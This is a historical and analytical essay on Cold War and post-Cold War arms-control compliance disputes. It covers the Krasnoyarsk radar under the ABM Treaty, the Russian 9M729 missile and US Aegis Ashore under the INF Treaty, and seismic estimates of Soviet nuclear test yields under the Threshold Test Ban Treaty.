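Many American officials went further and said that the Soviet Union was preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles, which article I of the treaty forbids. The administration said only that the radar and other Soviet activities, taken together, suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" such a defense. In June 1988 twenty senators wrote to Reagan that the radar was probably meant for "battle management", that is, for directing interceptors at incoming warheads. In their letter, which is attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant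 for National Security Affairs (Powell) to President*, they said that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in the nationwide defense that the United States had once planned, and that it stood near important missile bases. They added that the Soviet Union had given up at least six minutes of warning by building it so far inland.

The lost minutes are the best of these arguments, because a government that cares only about warning should want its radar as far forward as possible. But the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986), a secret report subtitled "Closing the Final Gap in Coverage for Ballistic Missile Early Warning", attributed the choice of site to nearby transport and lower costs, according to Hoffman. CIA director William Webster gave Reagan much the same account in July 1988. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*,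 he said that the Soviets needed to fill the gap and could not build on the country's northeastern edge because it was "all wasteland up there".

Losing six minutes also mattered less than it sounds. Podvig points out that the only American missiles that could exploit the northeastern gap were Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific, which were not suited to destroying Soviet missiles in a first strike. The Soviet Union probably built such an expensive radar anyway because the official plan called for complete coverage, and the planners wanted to finish the ring even where the threat was slight.

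The design was poorly suited to battle management. A radar beam's angular width is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A radar with a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 meters and a receiving antenna 80 meters across has a beam 19 to 25 kilometers wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometers. The Pushkino radar, with a wavelength of about a centimeter and an antenna 16 meters across, has a beam about 600 meters wide at that distance. Radars can locate an object more precisely than the width of the beam, but a beam thirty or forty times wider is a serious handicap.

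The radar was also fragile. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Gates told Congress such radars were open to direct attack and that nuclear explosions might blind them. In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of Congress to the site, where the visitors took more than a thousand photographs without interference. They found unfinished buildings with windows on most floors and no protection against nuclear blast.

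The radar could still have had a role in missile defense. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA specialist on strategic weapons, told Congress that it could pass its tracking data to other radars, which would then guide the interceptors. The Soviet Union had probably used its warning radars this way before. Podvig thinks the first two, finished in the late 1960s, mainly served the missile defense around Moscow. American intelligence agencies still disagreed about battle management in 1988. Gershwin added that the radar's usefulness to such a defense did not show that the Soviets intended to build one. Properly sited warning radars could also have passed on tracking data.

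The policy paper of November 1987 is the strongest evidence against the charge. Its signatories included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, who would have known about any plan for a nationwide defense. They told their own leadership, in secret, that American claims about such a plan did "not correspond to reality". They were also willing, as a last resort, to remove the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. A government about to break out of the treaty would have been unlikely to make this offer.

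American accusers therefore correctly identified the breach but misjudged the motive. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told Reagan that the only military reason for putting the radar at Krasnoyarsk was one that violated the treaty, but he overlooked cost. Mistaking the motive made the radar seem more dangerous than it was and hid a possible solution. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that the Soviets should have negotiated some leeway on the site with the United States. Instead they lied about the radar's purpose, which left them little credibility when they truthfully denied building a nationwide defense.

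### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union in turn accused the United States of breaking article VI with two radar projects. The United States was replacing old warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array radars, and neither place is on the periphery of American territory.

The 1988 instructions set out the American reply that both sites had warning radars before the treaty and that article VI(b) restricts only radars deployed "in the future". The treaty does not limit modernizing existing warning radars, so the United States did not think it needed explicit permission to replace them. On this reading, the treaty protected the sites as well as the equipment that was there in 1972. American officials added that the Soviets also claimed the right to modernize their own warning radars.

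This reply is convincing about the treaty's purpose, since radars in Greenland and England could do little to defend the American interior. It is weaker on the treaty's text, because the old radars were not phased arrays and Agreed Statement F puts special limits on large phased arrays. Building one where there was none before looks a lot like deploying it. Even the Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed with each other. Gerard Smith thought the new radars were probably violations, while Sidney Graybeal defended them.

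The Soviets also complained about new American radars in Texas and Georgia, which covered much of the United States. Article VI(b) requires such radars to be on the periphery and to face outward. TIME called the charge weak because the radars were on the periphery, but they covered 240 degrees. On a straight coastline only 180 degrees lie outward, so the other 60 face inland. The United States answered that a wide view reduced the number of sites needed and that the radars mainly watched the ocean. This is reasonable, but the treaty has no definition of "oriented outward" that would settle the dispute.

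Both governments knew where the American radars were and what they were for, but they interpreted the treaty differently. At Krasnoyarsk, however, the Soviet Union had misstated the radar's purpose. Soviet officials still presented the cases as equivalent and offered to mothball Krasnoyarsk if the United States did the same with Thule and Fylingdales, but the United States refused.

### The argument over "material breach"

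By 1988 American officials agreed that the radar was a violation but disagreed about whether to declare it a material breach, which would have let the United States claim a right to suspend or end the treaty. The treaty required a joint review by October, and Reagan's advisers met on 6 July to decide what to say there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988), the Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported the declaration, while the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it.

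Part of the dispute was over whether an unfinished radar could be a material breach of the treaty. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on, and described it as a structure that "someday could house a radar". Webster thought it was three or four years from completion. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviets to a burglar who has climbed in through a window and out again, and so has already committed the crime. Carlucci's side had the better legal argument, because the treaty limited large radars to give the other side years of notice, and the work already done at Krasnoyarsk had used up part of that time.

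The State Department's political arguments were stronger. The Soviets had stopped construction in October 1987 and had hinted that they might take the radar down, so it was hard to explain why the charge should become more serious now. Max Kampelman, one of the department's negotiators, warned that "material breach" were "magic words" that would signal an intention to leave the treaty, which hardly anyone in the room wanted to do. *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*, written for the National Security Council, added that the administration had no response ready and would look weaker than before if it made the declaration and then did nothing.

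As a compromise, Reagan instructed his delegation to demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar and to warn that a declaration might follow, while the Pentagon drew up possible responses. The review, held in Geneva in the last week of August, ended without agreement. The United States then announced that it could not sign a new strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported.

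Soviet leaders then offered to hand the site over to scientists. This would not have solved the problem, because even the unfinished buildings would have given the Soviet Union a head start on a working radar. Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz to insist that both antennas and the buildings that held them be destroyed, but thought the power supply and other support structures might stay.

Two days before he left office in January 1989, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the charge to a "Material Breach", according to another State Department *Editorial Note*. That September, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar, and dropped the earlier conditions. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, so the American refusal to sign one probably did more to get the radar dismantled than declaring a material breach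 would have.

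## Missile range and launcher design under the INF Treaty

The legality of the Krasnoyarsk radar depended on its purpose. The INF Treaty mostly avoided such questions because it defined weapons by their range and launcher. It banned possessing, producing, or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Missiles with the same range were legal on ships and aircraft.

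In the 2010s the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and Russia accused the United States of putting banned launchers in Romania. Russia defended its missile partly by citing how far it had flown in a test, but the treaty classified cruise missiles by how far they could fly. Russia also objected to the American launchers because of what they were able to fire, whereas the treaty classified a launcher by what launchers of its type had already held or fired.

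### How the treaty fixed range

The main definitions, from the text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, used four different kinds of test.

| Item | What decided its status | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Missile types that existed in 1987, such as the SS-20 and the Pershing II | The treaty named them | List |
| New ballistic missile | The longest range to which its owner had tested it | History |
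| New cruise missile | The distance it could cover "flying until fuel exhaustion" | Capability |
| Launcher | Whether any launcher of that type had contained or launched a banned missile | History |
| Cruise missile fired from a fixed test launcher on land | Whether its owner meant to use it from the ground | Purpose |

The INF Treaty listed missiles by name, which settled some arguments about range in advance. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Soviet Union held that the SS-23 had never flown 500 kilometers in a test. It had to destroy its SS-23s anyway because the treaty named them.

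For a new ballistic missile, the other side only had to measure the longest test flight, which is fairly easy because ballistic missiles follow a predictable path. The rule's weakness was that a single flight beyond 5,500 kilometers could take a missile out of the treaty. The lead American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, conceded this to senators in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The State Department then narrowed his answer, writing that the treaty could still cover a missile that made its long flight in one configuration, for example with a single warhead, and its shorter flights in another. The department did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

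Russia later tested the RS-26 in much this way. The missile flew about 5,800 kilometers in May 2012, but only 2,050 in two later tests. Both short flights ended at Sary-Shagan, where Russia tests missile-defense radars, so Russia may have been practicing how to get past defenses. It may also have wanted a missile for targets at intermediate range. The United States never called the RS-26 a violation. The worst plausible charge was circumvention, unless the payload had changed a great deal between tests.

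A cruise missile flies more like an airplane. It can turn, circle or come down early, so a test flight may reveal little about its maximum range. Suppose a cruise missile burns a quarter of a kilogram of fuel per kilometer, so that it needs 120 kilograms to fly 480 kilometers and 625 kilograms to fly 2,500. A missile with the larger tank could fly 480 kilometers in a test and look legal to anyone who tracked only that flight. The treaty defined range by fuel, which measured the threat better than test flights would have but was much harder to check from outside.

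The exception for test launchers let both sides test naval and air-launched cruise missiles from land, at any range. The launcher had to be fixed, used only for tests, and distinguishable from launchers for ground-based missiles. The missile's owner also had to have no intention of using it from the ground, so judging compliance again meant judging the owner's purpose.

### How Russia tested the 9M729

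*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, is the fullest public account the United States has given. Coats said that Russia's Novator design bureau had begun developing the 9M729 in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. He said Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, a test the treaty would have allowed for a naval missile. Russia then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests showed that the missile could fly a banned distance and be launched from a vehicle.

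The Diplomat (2018) observed that Russia had technically never tested a mobile ground-launched cruise missile to a banned range. This is consistent with the American account, but it does not clear Russia. Once Russia had fired a 9M729 from an operational mobile launcher, every missile of that type counted as ground-launched. Its legal range was then the distance it could fly on a full tank, which earlier flights from the fixed launcher had shown to be well over 500 kilometers. If Russia had always meant to deploy the missile on land, those earlier flights were illegal as well.

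If Coats had the facts right, there was little left to interpret. The weak point in the public case was the claim that both launchers had fired the same missile. Novator was developing several similar cruise missiles at the time, and Coats himself thought Russia had counted on its lawful tests at the same site to provide cover. In October 2014, a source in Russia's defense ministry described a 2,600-kilometer flight in 2013 as the test of a "naval cruise missile", launched from land to save money and simplify data collection. If all the long flights were of a naval missile, and all the mobile launches were of a different missile that looked like it, Russia had done nothing wrong. According to The Diplomat, ruling this out would presumably take methods such as intercepting telemetry, and the United States did not publish any intercepts.

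### Years without published evidence

Russia began the tests in 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had not at first assumed the tests were illegal, because Russia could have been developing a naval or air-launched missile. Analysts learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Withholding judgment was a sensible way to handle an ambiguous test, but it took years. The Obama administration informed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and published its finding in July 2014. Two senators asked whether the administration had held back to protect the ratification of New START. The dates do not rule this out, but the difficulty of identifying the missile could explain the delay on its own.

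The 2014 finding neither named the missile nor cited any evidence. Outside experts suspected a short-range cruise missile called the R-500, then the RS-26, then a naval missile that Russia had fired from the wrong kind of launcher. American officials eventually ruled out the first two, and in November 2017 they released the missile's designation, 9M729.

The United States told Russia much more than it told the public. By 2017 it had given Russia the designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that developed the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?* reported that Russia still maintained it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. This is hard to believe, because Russia had been given the coordinates of its own tests. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information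 to find out how the United States had detected the violation. The United States had a similar worry in the 1980s, when it refused to tell the Soviet Union which telemetry channels it needed.

A government can have good reason to keep its evidence secret, but people outside the two governments could then judge the charge only by how far they trusted the accuser. Earlier American charges against the Soviet Union had a mixed record, so a reader in 2015 had reason to take the accusation seriously but not to treat it as proven. The case became stronger after November 2017, when the United States named the missile and Russia immediately acknowledged it. A government might keep a lawful short-range missile secret, but it would have had little reason to let a treaty dispute run for four years rather than identify the missile.

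NATO hardened its position late in the dispute. In October 2018 its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the allies agreed that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December the foreign ministers stated that the 9M729 violated the treaty, according to the UK government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*. NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* repeated the finding in February 2019. The United States had reportedly shared some of its intelligence with European governments by then. Those governments wanted to keep the treaty, so their agreement suggests that the evidence was persuasive. But they seem to have relied largely on what the Americans showed them, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

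### Russia's defense

In November 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the American claims "fabrications". He said that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the short-range Iskander system, and that it had flown "less than 480 km" when Russia fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017. That figure applied to only one flight, and outsiders had no way to know whether the missile had carried a full tank of fuel. It also did not cover the earlier flights from the fixed launcher, and Coats said that Russia had refused to answer questions about them.

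On 23 January 2019 Russia displayed the canister of its 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés and the press. Russian officials said that the missile was a little longer than the similar 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length added no range. American and NATO officials stayed away and called the event a publicity exercise. They would have learned little by attending, because a closed canister shows roughly how long a missile is but not how much of that length is fuel tank.

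### The missile in Ukraine

The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and the public evidence hardly changed for six years. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Another Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since August and twice in 2022. A military source said that one fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Images of debris from an attack that day on Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv, showed two fragments marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile analyst at Middlebury College, said the parts were consistent with how he expected the missile to look.

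In February 2026, *Exclusive-Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) reported that Lewis and analysts at the defense intelligence company Janes had examined further images and thought the debris very likely came from the 9M729. Ukrainian prosecutors also gave the 1,200-kilometer figure. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. *Ukraine* (Bossi, 2026) described apparent wreckage from another 9M729 after strikes on Kyiv in late May. Russia has not given its side. According to Dawn's *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine* (2025), the Kremlin's spokesman sent reporters to the defense ministry, which did not answer Reuters.

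The figure of 1,200 kilometers comes only from Ukrainian officials, who have an obvious interest in the story because their country is at war with Russia. But the distance can be roughly checked on a map. Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory, so a missile launched from Russia must have flown farther than both the treaty's limit and the maximum Ryabkov gave. This inference would not hold if the missile was launched from Belarus, which is much closer, but neither Reuters report mentions a launch from there.

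The simpler explanation is that the missile had the longer range all along, as the United States had said since 2014. Russia could also have extended the range after August 2019, when no treaty prohibited it, but that would have meant more than doubling it from 480 to 1,200 kilometers, probably by making room for much more fuel, while keeping the same designation. The combat flights matter because the treaty's test for a cruise missile was how far it could fly, and because the evidence does not come from American intelligence.

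The 9M729 was therefore very probably a violation. It was also close to what the treaty was mainly meant to ban, since a mobile land launcher is easier to hide than a ship or an aircraft, and Reuters cites an estimated range of 2,500 kilometers, enough to reach most of Europe. If Coats described the tests correctly, Russia also cheated, because it arranged its flights around a provision it evidently understood and then denied the result.

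### Aegis Ashore

Russia's main countercharge concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the US Navy's missile-defense system. The United States brought a site in Romania into operation in May 2016 and planned another in Poland. The sites fire interceptors from a version of the Mk 41, a launcher that American warships use for Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Russian foreign ministry, quoted by APA via the news agency TASS, called the deployment "a flagrant violation" because such launchers could fire Tomahawks.

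The State Department replied in December 2017 with a fact sheet, most of which appears in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). The department said that Aegis Ashore had never contained, launched or been tested for launching a banned missile. It added that the land version shared some structural components with the ship's launcher but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment for a Tomahawk. The interceptors were legal because the treaty exempted missiles developed and tested solely to hit objects above the earth's surface.

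Russia did have an argument from the text, but it overlooked the treaty's more specific rule, which classified a launcher by what others of its type had contained or launched. The argument relied on the treaty's definition of a launcher of ground-launched cruise missiles as a mechanism "for launching" them. A Tomahawk fired from land would be a ground-launched missile, so a launcher on land that could fire one might seem to qualify already. However, ships had fired only sea-launched Tomahawks from the Mk 41, and those did not count under the more specific rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* noted that the United States never fired a banned missile from a Mk 41 on land while the treaty was in force.

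The factual dispute about wiring and software is harder to judge. The Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* reports that Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, admitted that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser". An article in Peace Magazine claimed that the mechanical and electronic components were unmodified from those on warships. Software is invisible from a satellite and fairly easy to change, so Russia had only the American government's word for the most important difference.

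On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometers from a Mk 41 on land. The Pentagon appeared to have bolted the launcher to a trailer. A spokesperson told Janes that the tested system was not the same as Aegis Ashore. The test showed that a Mk 41 could fire a Tomahawk from land, but it did not prove an earlier breach, since the missile and launcher already existed and were not difficult to combine quickly. Had the treaty still been in force, the test would have made every launcher "of that type" illegal, and the two governments would have had to argue about whether the Romanian launchers were the same type.

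The treaty's text did not support Russia's charge that the US launchers in Romania violated the INF Treaty, and nobody has shown publicly that they could have fired a Tomahawk without new equipment. The charge was stronger as a complaint about the treaty's purpose, because if the United States could have converted the sites quickly, it could have prepared for a banned deployment without breaking a rule. But that complaint concerned what the United States might do later, while Russia had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729 missile, according to Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence.

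### Target missiles and armed drones

Russia also objected to the missiles the United States used as targets when testing its missile defenses. One of them, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II ICBMs and flew about 1,000 kilometers. Article VII allowed such boosters if their stages were of existing types not used in the banned missiles, if they were used only to test objects other than themselves, and if they flew from fixed, above-ground launchers at declared sites. Each side could have up to 35 such launchers. The United States said it had met all these conditions and notified Russia of its activities. Arms Control Wonk (2014) asked why Moscow, if it was really so concerned, had accepted converted silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base. The flights may have given American engineers useful practice with missiles of a banned range, but the negotiators had knowingly allowed that.

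The charge about armed drones had better support in the treaty's text. The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons. An armed Predator drone nearly fits this description. The Congressional Research Service suggests that drones may not count as unmanned because pilots on the ground control them, but this reading is strained. The State Department had a better argument, that a "missile" makes a one-way trip. The treaty's range rule supports this argument because it measures a cruise missile's flight "from the point of launch to the point of impact", and a drone is supposed to land.

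The United States and Russia agreed on what American armed drones did but disagreed on whether the treaty banned them. The American reading, that it did not, fits the treaty's purpose better, because the negotiators were trying to eliminate missiles like the SS-20 and the Pershing II. According to the State Department, Russia was also developing armed drones, which makes it doubtful that Moscow believed its own charge.

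### What inspections could have settled

Inspection rights under the INF Treaty lasted 13 years and ended in 2001, about seven years before Russia began testing the 9M729. Even before that, inspectors could visit only certain sites. Either side could still call a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission, but the commission could not order anyone to open a missile. It met in November 2016, for the first time in sixteen years, and again in December 2017, but neither meeting settled anything.

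The two sides made their last attempt to settle the dispute in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly a banned distance. In return, the United States would show that it could not convert its launchers in Romania to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that the United States could not confirm the missile's range by inspecting it.

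She was right about a closed canister and about a demonstration flight for which Russia filled the tank, but probably wrong about a proper examination. Inspectors who could choose a missile at random from a deployed battalion, open it, and measure the tank and engine would not need great precision to tell a range of 480 kilometers from one of 2,500. In the earlier example, the longer flight takes five times as much fuel. The inspectors would have had trouble only if the true range was close to 500 kilometers, which the United States was not alleging. Nothing in the press reports suggests that Russia offered this much access, and by then it had been denying the charge for more than five years.

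The United States also had a reason to reject an exchange that treated the two charges as equivalent, much as it had refused to trade Thule and Fylingdales for Krasnoyarsk. But it could have opened the Romanian site to Russian inspectors without giving up its demands on the 9M729. A visit could have confirmed which hardware was missing, but it could not have ruled out the United States installing it later. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that any amount of openness would have satisfied Putin, who seemed to object mainly to the presence of missile defenses in Europe.

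## Soviet test yields and the 150-kiloton limit

In the 1970s and 1980s, American analysts had no access to Soviet nuclear test sites. They estimated the size of each explosion from ground vibrations recorded thousands of kilometers away, using a formula derived mainly from explosions in Nevada. Without a correction, that formula made Soviet tests look about three times as large as they were.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. The limit took effect in 1976, and both governments said they were observing it, although the Senate did not consent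 to ratification until 1990.

Weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The two sides therefore agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but they gave no figure for "slight". Either side could ask for consultations about such breaches.

### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the body of the earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the amplitude of these waves at many stations, adjust for distance and take the logarithm. The average is the explosion's body-wave magnitude, which rises with yield roughly as

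magnitude = a + b × log(yield),

with the yield in kilotons and the logarithm to base 10.

Analysts find a and b from explosions of known yield. Both numbers depend on the rock around the explosion, because some rock turns more of the energy into seismic waves, and on the ground much farther down. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, explains that Nevada is geologically young and active, and that the mantle beneath it is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, stable ground that lets the waves through. This mostly raises a for Semipalatinsk. The slope b can also differ, probably because larger explosions produce relatively more low-frequency waves, which hot rock absorbs less.

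*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for well-contained Nevada explosions below the water table. Suppose the Soviet Union sets off an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, the treaty limit.

1. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176.
2. At Semipalatinsk, the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08.
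3. An analyst using the Nevada numbers solves 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield) and gets a logarithm of 2.67.
4. That corresponds to about 470 kilotons.

The same explosion in Nevada would have a magnitude of only 5.68. The difference of 0.40 is the bias, which an analyst has to subtract from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula.

American experts had seen this error nine years before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the ground also absorbs less seismic energy than in Nevada. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

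### How the United States came to allege a violation

As a partial remedy, the treaty required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct testing area. But President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he preferred to seek a complete test ban, and senators later withheld approval partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two sides did not exchange yields until June 1988. The United States had thus delayed ratification partly because it lacked data that ratification would have provided, although many experts doubted the value of yields that nobody could check independently.

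The size of the correction was disputed from the start. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, write that Defense Department studies had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, but that the government refused to accept them. In 1977 it adopted a correction of 0.2 magnitude units, although they say the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes the same decision as a way to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now appeared lawful, but within a year the Soviets again seemed to be testing at about twice the limit. The Carter administration may well have welcomed the correction for political reasons, but the correction was too small. The table uses the two published formulas to show how large a lawful 150-kiloton test would appear with different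 corrections. The government's formula was classified, so its results would have differed somewhat.

| Correction (magnitude units) | Where it comes from | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | American practice before 1977 | 470 kilotons |
| 0.20 | American practice from 1977 | 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Evernden and Marsh's value for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site | 170 kilotons |
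| 0.40 | The two published formulas at 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk | 130 kilotons |

With a correction of 0.2, a lawful test would still have looked like a gross violation, not far from Heritage's factor of two. A correction that is too large can hide a real violation. If the right figure is 0.40, an analyst who subtracts 0.45 will mistake a 175-kiloton test for a lawful one.

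The Reagan administration reported a "likely violation" in 1984 and was still reporting one in March 1987, when it said the finding applied to "a number of tests". The Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection* cites claims that the largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, well above the treaty's limit of 150. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes put the seven largest at close to 150 kilotons.

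The accusers also pointed out that the largest Soviet magnitudes rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. If the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit at first, it must have exceeded the limit later. But the Semipalatinsk formula puts a magnitude of 5.8 at only about 63 kilotons, so the early tests were probably well below the limit. The Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya. The magnitude of 6.2 is harder to reconcile with the limit, because the formula puts it at about 215 kilotons. A reading 0.1 lower, however, would give 158 kilotons.

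### The seismologists' objections

Seismologists could also estimate the yields from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface and largely bypass the hot mantle under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh compared these estimates with yields calculated from P waves using the uncorrected Nevada formula. The P-wave yields were three to four times as large, so at least one set of estimates was wrong.

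Defenders of the higher yields could answer that an explosion releases stress already stored in the rock, which disturbs the Rayleigh waves. Evernden and Marsh replied that there was no evidence of a serious disturbance in the large Soviet tests. More recent work gives some support to doubts about using these waves. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, found that an explosion's depth also affects its surface waves significantly, and they describe yield estimates from these waves as poor. Rayleigh waves alone would therefore have been an unreliable basis for the correction.

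Two other methods also supported a bias correction much larger than 0.2. P waves that pass through hot rock arrive late as well as weak, and Soviet bulletins had published arrival times at a station in Semipalatinsk for decades. From these times, Evernden and Marsh calculated a bias of 0.45. The other method, which used the mix of frequencies in the waves, reportedly gave 0.35, with a possible error of 0.1.

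Evernden and Marsh also compared the two countries' testing programs. They argued that similar weapons should require similar patterns of test yields, and found that the patterns matched if the bias was close to the seismological estimate. This evidence is weaker because it assumes that Soviet designers worked much as American ones did.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, scientific panels repeatedly urged the government to increase its correction, and it did so several times over the decade. The government nevertheless kept its finding of a "likely violation".

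### The scatter that remains

Even with the right correction, estimates vary from one explosion to the next. In the 1980s the government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so 95 percent of estimates should fall between half and twice the true yield. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would therefore appear to exceed the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that among twenty such tests, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will appear to be 225 kilotons or more. An analyst who picks the largest readings out of a long series will almost always find an apparent violation.

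Averaging twenty estimates with independent errors would cut the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.17, but it would leave any bias in place.

The uncertainty also led officials to exaggerate how easily the Soviet Union could cheat. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official, told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability" a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment found this misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would look like 150 or less was below 1 in 40, and the chance that two in a row would was about 1 in 1,600. The second figure assumes that the errors are independent, but an excessive correction for the Soviet site would make every test there look smaller. Calibrating the site was therefore more important than reducing the scatter in the estimates.

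The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. This comparison is a useful control because the American government knew its own yields and did not think it was breaking the treaty. The Office concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit, and that the best estimate of this limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. It cited statistical studies by Livermore, an American weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to defend Soviet testing.

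The seismologists still disagreed about the largest tests. Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for five of them, averaging about 175, even after subtracting a correction of 0.45. Sykes and his colleagues, whose figures the Office of Technology Assessment published, calculated an average of 153 kilotons from the P waves of the six largest Semipalatinsk tests, with a correction of only 0.35. A larger correction should produce lower yields, so the two groups must also have used different magnitudes or different yield formulas.

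Differences within the test site could explain part of the excess that Evernden and Marsh found. Ringdal (1989) used yields published by the Soviets and found that the relation between magnitude and yield differed between the northeastern and southwestern parts of the Shagan River testing area near Semipalatinsk. A later analysis put the difference at 0.07 magnitude units, which changes an estimated yield by about 24 percent. The Soviet Union may also have exceeded the limit slightly a few times, by accident or on purpose. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that, given the error in such estimates, a violation would become likely only if an estimate reached 180 or 190 kilotons.

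### Measuring at the test sites

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. Velikhov, who took members of Congress to the Krasnoyarsk radar a year later, had to overcome strong opposition to the project from the Soviet military. The Americans began work on the first station near Semipalatinsk that July. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests and wanted the United States to do the same, and Hoffman reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee told its propaganda department to exploit the project.

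The military also insisted that the Americans switch off the instruments if Soviet testing resumed, as it did in February 1987. The stations therefore could not record the explosions in dispute, but they could record distant earthquakes. Evernden and Marsh considered these the ideal way to measure the bias, because waves rising to the station cross the same mantle that an explosion's waves cross on their way down.

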